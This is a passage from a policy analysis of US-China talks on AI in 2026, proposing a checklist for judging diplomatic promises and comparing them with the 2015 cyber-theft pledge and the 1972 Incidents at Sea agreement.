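After the May meeting both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out that they defined it differently. Washington had added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". In September the Chinese text included those two conditions too, but put "respect" before them. Each side had added its own condition, and both could still interpret the phrase as they liked.

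"Human control" carries a similar risk. Officials can test a shared phrase by asking each other for one thing it forbids and one thing it allows. If the examples conflict, the two sides have agreed only on the wording. They should also compare the Chinese and English versions line by line before the leaders meet, because a translator's choice between "should" and "will" can determine whether a sentence is advice or a promise.

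### A checklist for the weeks after

Good wording makes a breach easier to see, but someone still has to look. These five checks need no inspectors or secret information.

1. **A named office.** Each government tells the other which office is responsible and who runs it.
2. **A date.** The text gives a deadline for the first step, in days or months.
3. **A first exercise or exchange.** The two offices do something together, even if it is only a test message.
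4. **A public trace.** Outsiders can find the promise in writing and can see that the first step took place.
5. **A reply to the first breach.** When one side misses a deadline or ignores a message, the other responds in a way that both had expected.

The first two checks matter more than they seem to. When American and Chinese officials met in Beijing in August 2024, they agreed to arrange a video call between military commanders and a second round of AI talks (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). The commanders spoke about two weeks later, but the AI talks never happened. The call was easier to arrange, but it was also clear which two people should make it, whereas the AI talks needed several ministries to agree on a delegation, an agenda and a date.

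"As soon as possible" is a warning sign for the same reason. In September the two militaries used that phrase for their memorandum on crisis communication, so the memorandum has no deadline to miss, and neither does the incident channel.

Officials speak more freely when they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper, so the public record can be very brief. A statement such as "The two offices exchanged a test message on 20 January" would show that the line works without revealing anything confidential.

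A breach is the hardest item to plan for, because raising it during friendly preparations sounds like an accusation. It is still easier to discuss before anyone has broken the promise. The reply should begin in private, with a question to the responsible office, since many apparent breaches will be mistakes. If the office does not answer, a minister can ask. Public criticism comes later, and a penalty later still. For Miami, officials could put most of the checklist into three sentences:

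> By 15 January 2027 each side will name the office that sends and receives alerts about AI incidents. The two offices will exchange a first test message by 31 January and will announce that they have done so. If either side misses a date or does not answer a message, the heads of the offices will speak within seven days.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Xi has made a promise about technology to an American president before, and its history shows how hard it is to judge whether such a promise worked. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" carried out "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

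The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. China could break into an American defence ministry computer, or even a company's network, without violating it if it wanted the information for military purposes. The pledge also would not have forbidden the theft of millions of US government personnel records, which American officials had discovered earlier that year.

The two governments followed up better on cybercrime than they have on AI. They promised ministerial talks twice a year, the first before the end of 2015, and a hotline for disputes over requests for help. The Justice and Homeland Security departments were responsible on the American side, and the Ministry of Public Security took part for China. The first session took place in Washington in early December.

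In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, published figures on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working in China's interest. It had counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. On its face, this suggested that two paragraphs in a pair of fact sheets had been remarkably effective.

FireEye's count began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, which makes it harder to credit the pledge for the decline. The company pointed to several possible causes: Xi was reorganising the armed forces and taking tighter control of their hackers, security researchers were exposing Chinese operations, and Washington had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. It is also hard to tell the purpose of the break-ins from their number, and a fall in military spying would have lowered FireEye's total without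 any change in commercial theft.

Others give the diplomacy more credit. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, when the Obama administration was preparing sanctions and Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington to prevent them. John Carlin, who then ran the Justice Department's national security division, later argued that criminal charges and the threat of sanctions had changed Chinese behaviour. If he is right, the fall was due more to this pressure than to the pledge, which formalised China's concession.

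Sceptics suspect that the hackers simply became harder to detect. Much of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were more careful. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies since the pledge, starting the day after Obama and Xi spoke.

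American prosecutors later described further thefts. In November 2017 they charged three men from a security firm in Guangzhou, partly over the theft of satellite-navigation data from the American company Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in those charges of ordering the theft. In December 2018 they charged two men they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security in a campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said China had broken its commitment. The Chinese government said the accusations were fabricated.

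Most plausibly, American pressure and China's own reorganisation together reduced the most conspicuous hacking for a year or two, and more discreet hackers then resumed the theft. The pledge helped by giving Washington a definite commitment that it could accuse Beijing of breaking. But whether a theft breached the pledge depended on the thief's intent, which investigators can rarely prove, and the two governments had not agreed how to respond to a breach. The charges over the Trimble theft came some 20 months after it ended, under a different president.

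The lesson for AI is to promise actions that leave a record, such as answering a test message within 15 minutes, because both offices would see the response time. A pledge that "neither side will misuse AI" would repeat the weakness of the 2015 pledge. It would also help to choose the measure of compliance in advance. FireEye's figures became the public test of the 2015 pledge only because a private company happened to have been counting.

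### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Either collision might have led to shooting between two nuclear powers.

The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit. The two navies had negotiated the rules themselves. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at ships. Each navy would give warning of dangerous exercises. After an incident, the navies would exchange information through their attachés.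 Their officers would also meet every year to review incidents.

The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the other crises of the early 1980s, and it remained in force with Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. John Lehman, the Navy secretary in 1985, thought dangerous encounters had become far rarer than in the 1960s. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but that dispute was over passage through territorial waters, which the agreement on the high seas did not settle.

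The agreement succeeded partly because it limited how the two navies behaved without requiring either to give up a ship or a mission. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances between vessels, but the Americans considered these unworkable and the final text left them out. Each captain also had a personal interest in the rules, because his own crew would suffer in a collision.

Breaches were also easy to see, because the crew of the other ship witnessed them and often had photographs. Naval officers from both sides then discussed them away from the press, and could settle a complaint without asking their presidents to admit fault. The yearly meeting mattered because it took place whether or not relations were good.

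Most of this could carry over to the alert channel. The channel would regulate conduct without requiring either side to give anything up, and if the staff of the two desks also met regularly, the same specialists would deal with each other repeatedly. The comparison is weaker for AI in weapons, because a captain can see a gun turning towards him but not whether software aimed it. It fails almost completely for limits on training, which would restrict strength rather than conduct.

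Moscow also mostly kept the naval talks out of its quarrels with Washington, which Beijing has not done with its own military contacts.

### How the 2026 meetings score

The table applies the checklist to the AI promises made at each meeting, using the public record up to early December 2026. "Partly" means that some of the evidence exists or that only one government supplied it.

| Check | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
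|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | A dialogue between governments | Regular exchanges and an incident channel | People involved in major military operations |
| Named office | **Partly.** No office at first; Bessent and He Lifeng later took the lead | **No.** Neither text has one, and EconoTimes found no public word on staffing | **No.** Neither side has given the task to a defence ministry |
| Date | **No.** The Chinese statement had none | **Partly.** November for the exchange, nothing for the channel | **No** |
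| First exercise or exchange | **Yes.** The two teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September | **No.** No separate session or test message has come to light | **No.** Little time has passed |
| Public trace | **Partly.** A Chinese statement, American interviews and reports of the New York talks | **Partly.** Two matching texts, but no record of what followed | **No.** No written text contains the promise |
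| Reply to the first breach | **Not tested** | **Unclear.** Neither side has publicly explained what became of the November exchange | **Not tested** |

The May announcement was vague, but the talks it promised took place about four months later. In July, Reuters' sources had expected talks before Xi's visit, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily reported on the talks the day after they took place. Judging by a state television headline, the Chinese Commerce Ministry counted them as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, which would explain why both September texts refer to the "next" exchange.

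The September promise has the best text, but the follow-up has been disappointing. On 10 November, almost seven weeks later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Two weeks after that, Gilad Abiri was already proposing in the Chinese outlet Caixin what the dialogue should discuss next, though a caption with his article still listed the exchange as scheduled for November. If officials did hold it, a one-sentence confirmation from either government would change two of the marks.

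The marks for November are low partly because no one could have set up military talks in two weeks. But officials had two months after Washington to prepare the missing text, and they can still supply it in Miami.

### Empty talks or first steps

Sceptics can argue from this record that the talks lack substance, and that each announcement brings a day of good headlines while chips and training go on as before. Harding, writing before the September meeting, found few major outcomes and no structural change in Beijing, and advised against expecting much from later summits. The second round of AI talks promised in 2024 never happened, and neither government has said whether the November exchange took place.

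The opposing view is that agreements to reduce risk nearly always begin with meetings that look empty. AI Safety in China credits the 2024 talks in Geneva with producing the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons later that year. That link is hard to prove, but the talks did not prevent the agreement. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) consider the long-term prospects promising, and Beijing was equally positive in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing's statement is weak evidence, because governments usually praise their own dialogues.

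A more useful Chinese source is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to state television. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had very little time in September and so left specific questions for November. The commentary said the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. It added that the incident channel must not remain a verbal promise. An American sceptic would ask for much the same. The silence after November is more worrying because the details were supposed to come then.

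ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) falls between the two views, reporting that the September meeting launched the dialogue but left the hardest disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved. Sceptics are right that a dialogue will not settle those disputes, but that is too high a standard for an incident channel, which only has to work when someone needs it.

For now, the first-steps reading fits May, when a loose promise led to real talks, and the sceptical reading fits November. Either could still prove right about September. The channel is technically simple and the presidents have already approved it, so technical difficulty will be a poor excuse if the two governments have not exchanged a test message by the spring of 2027.
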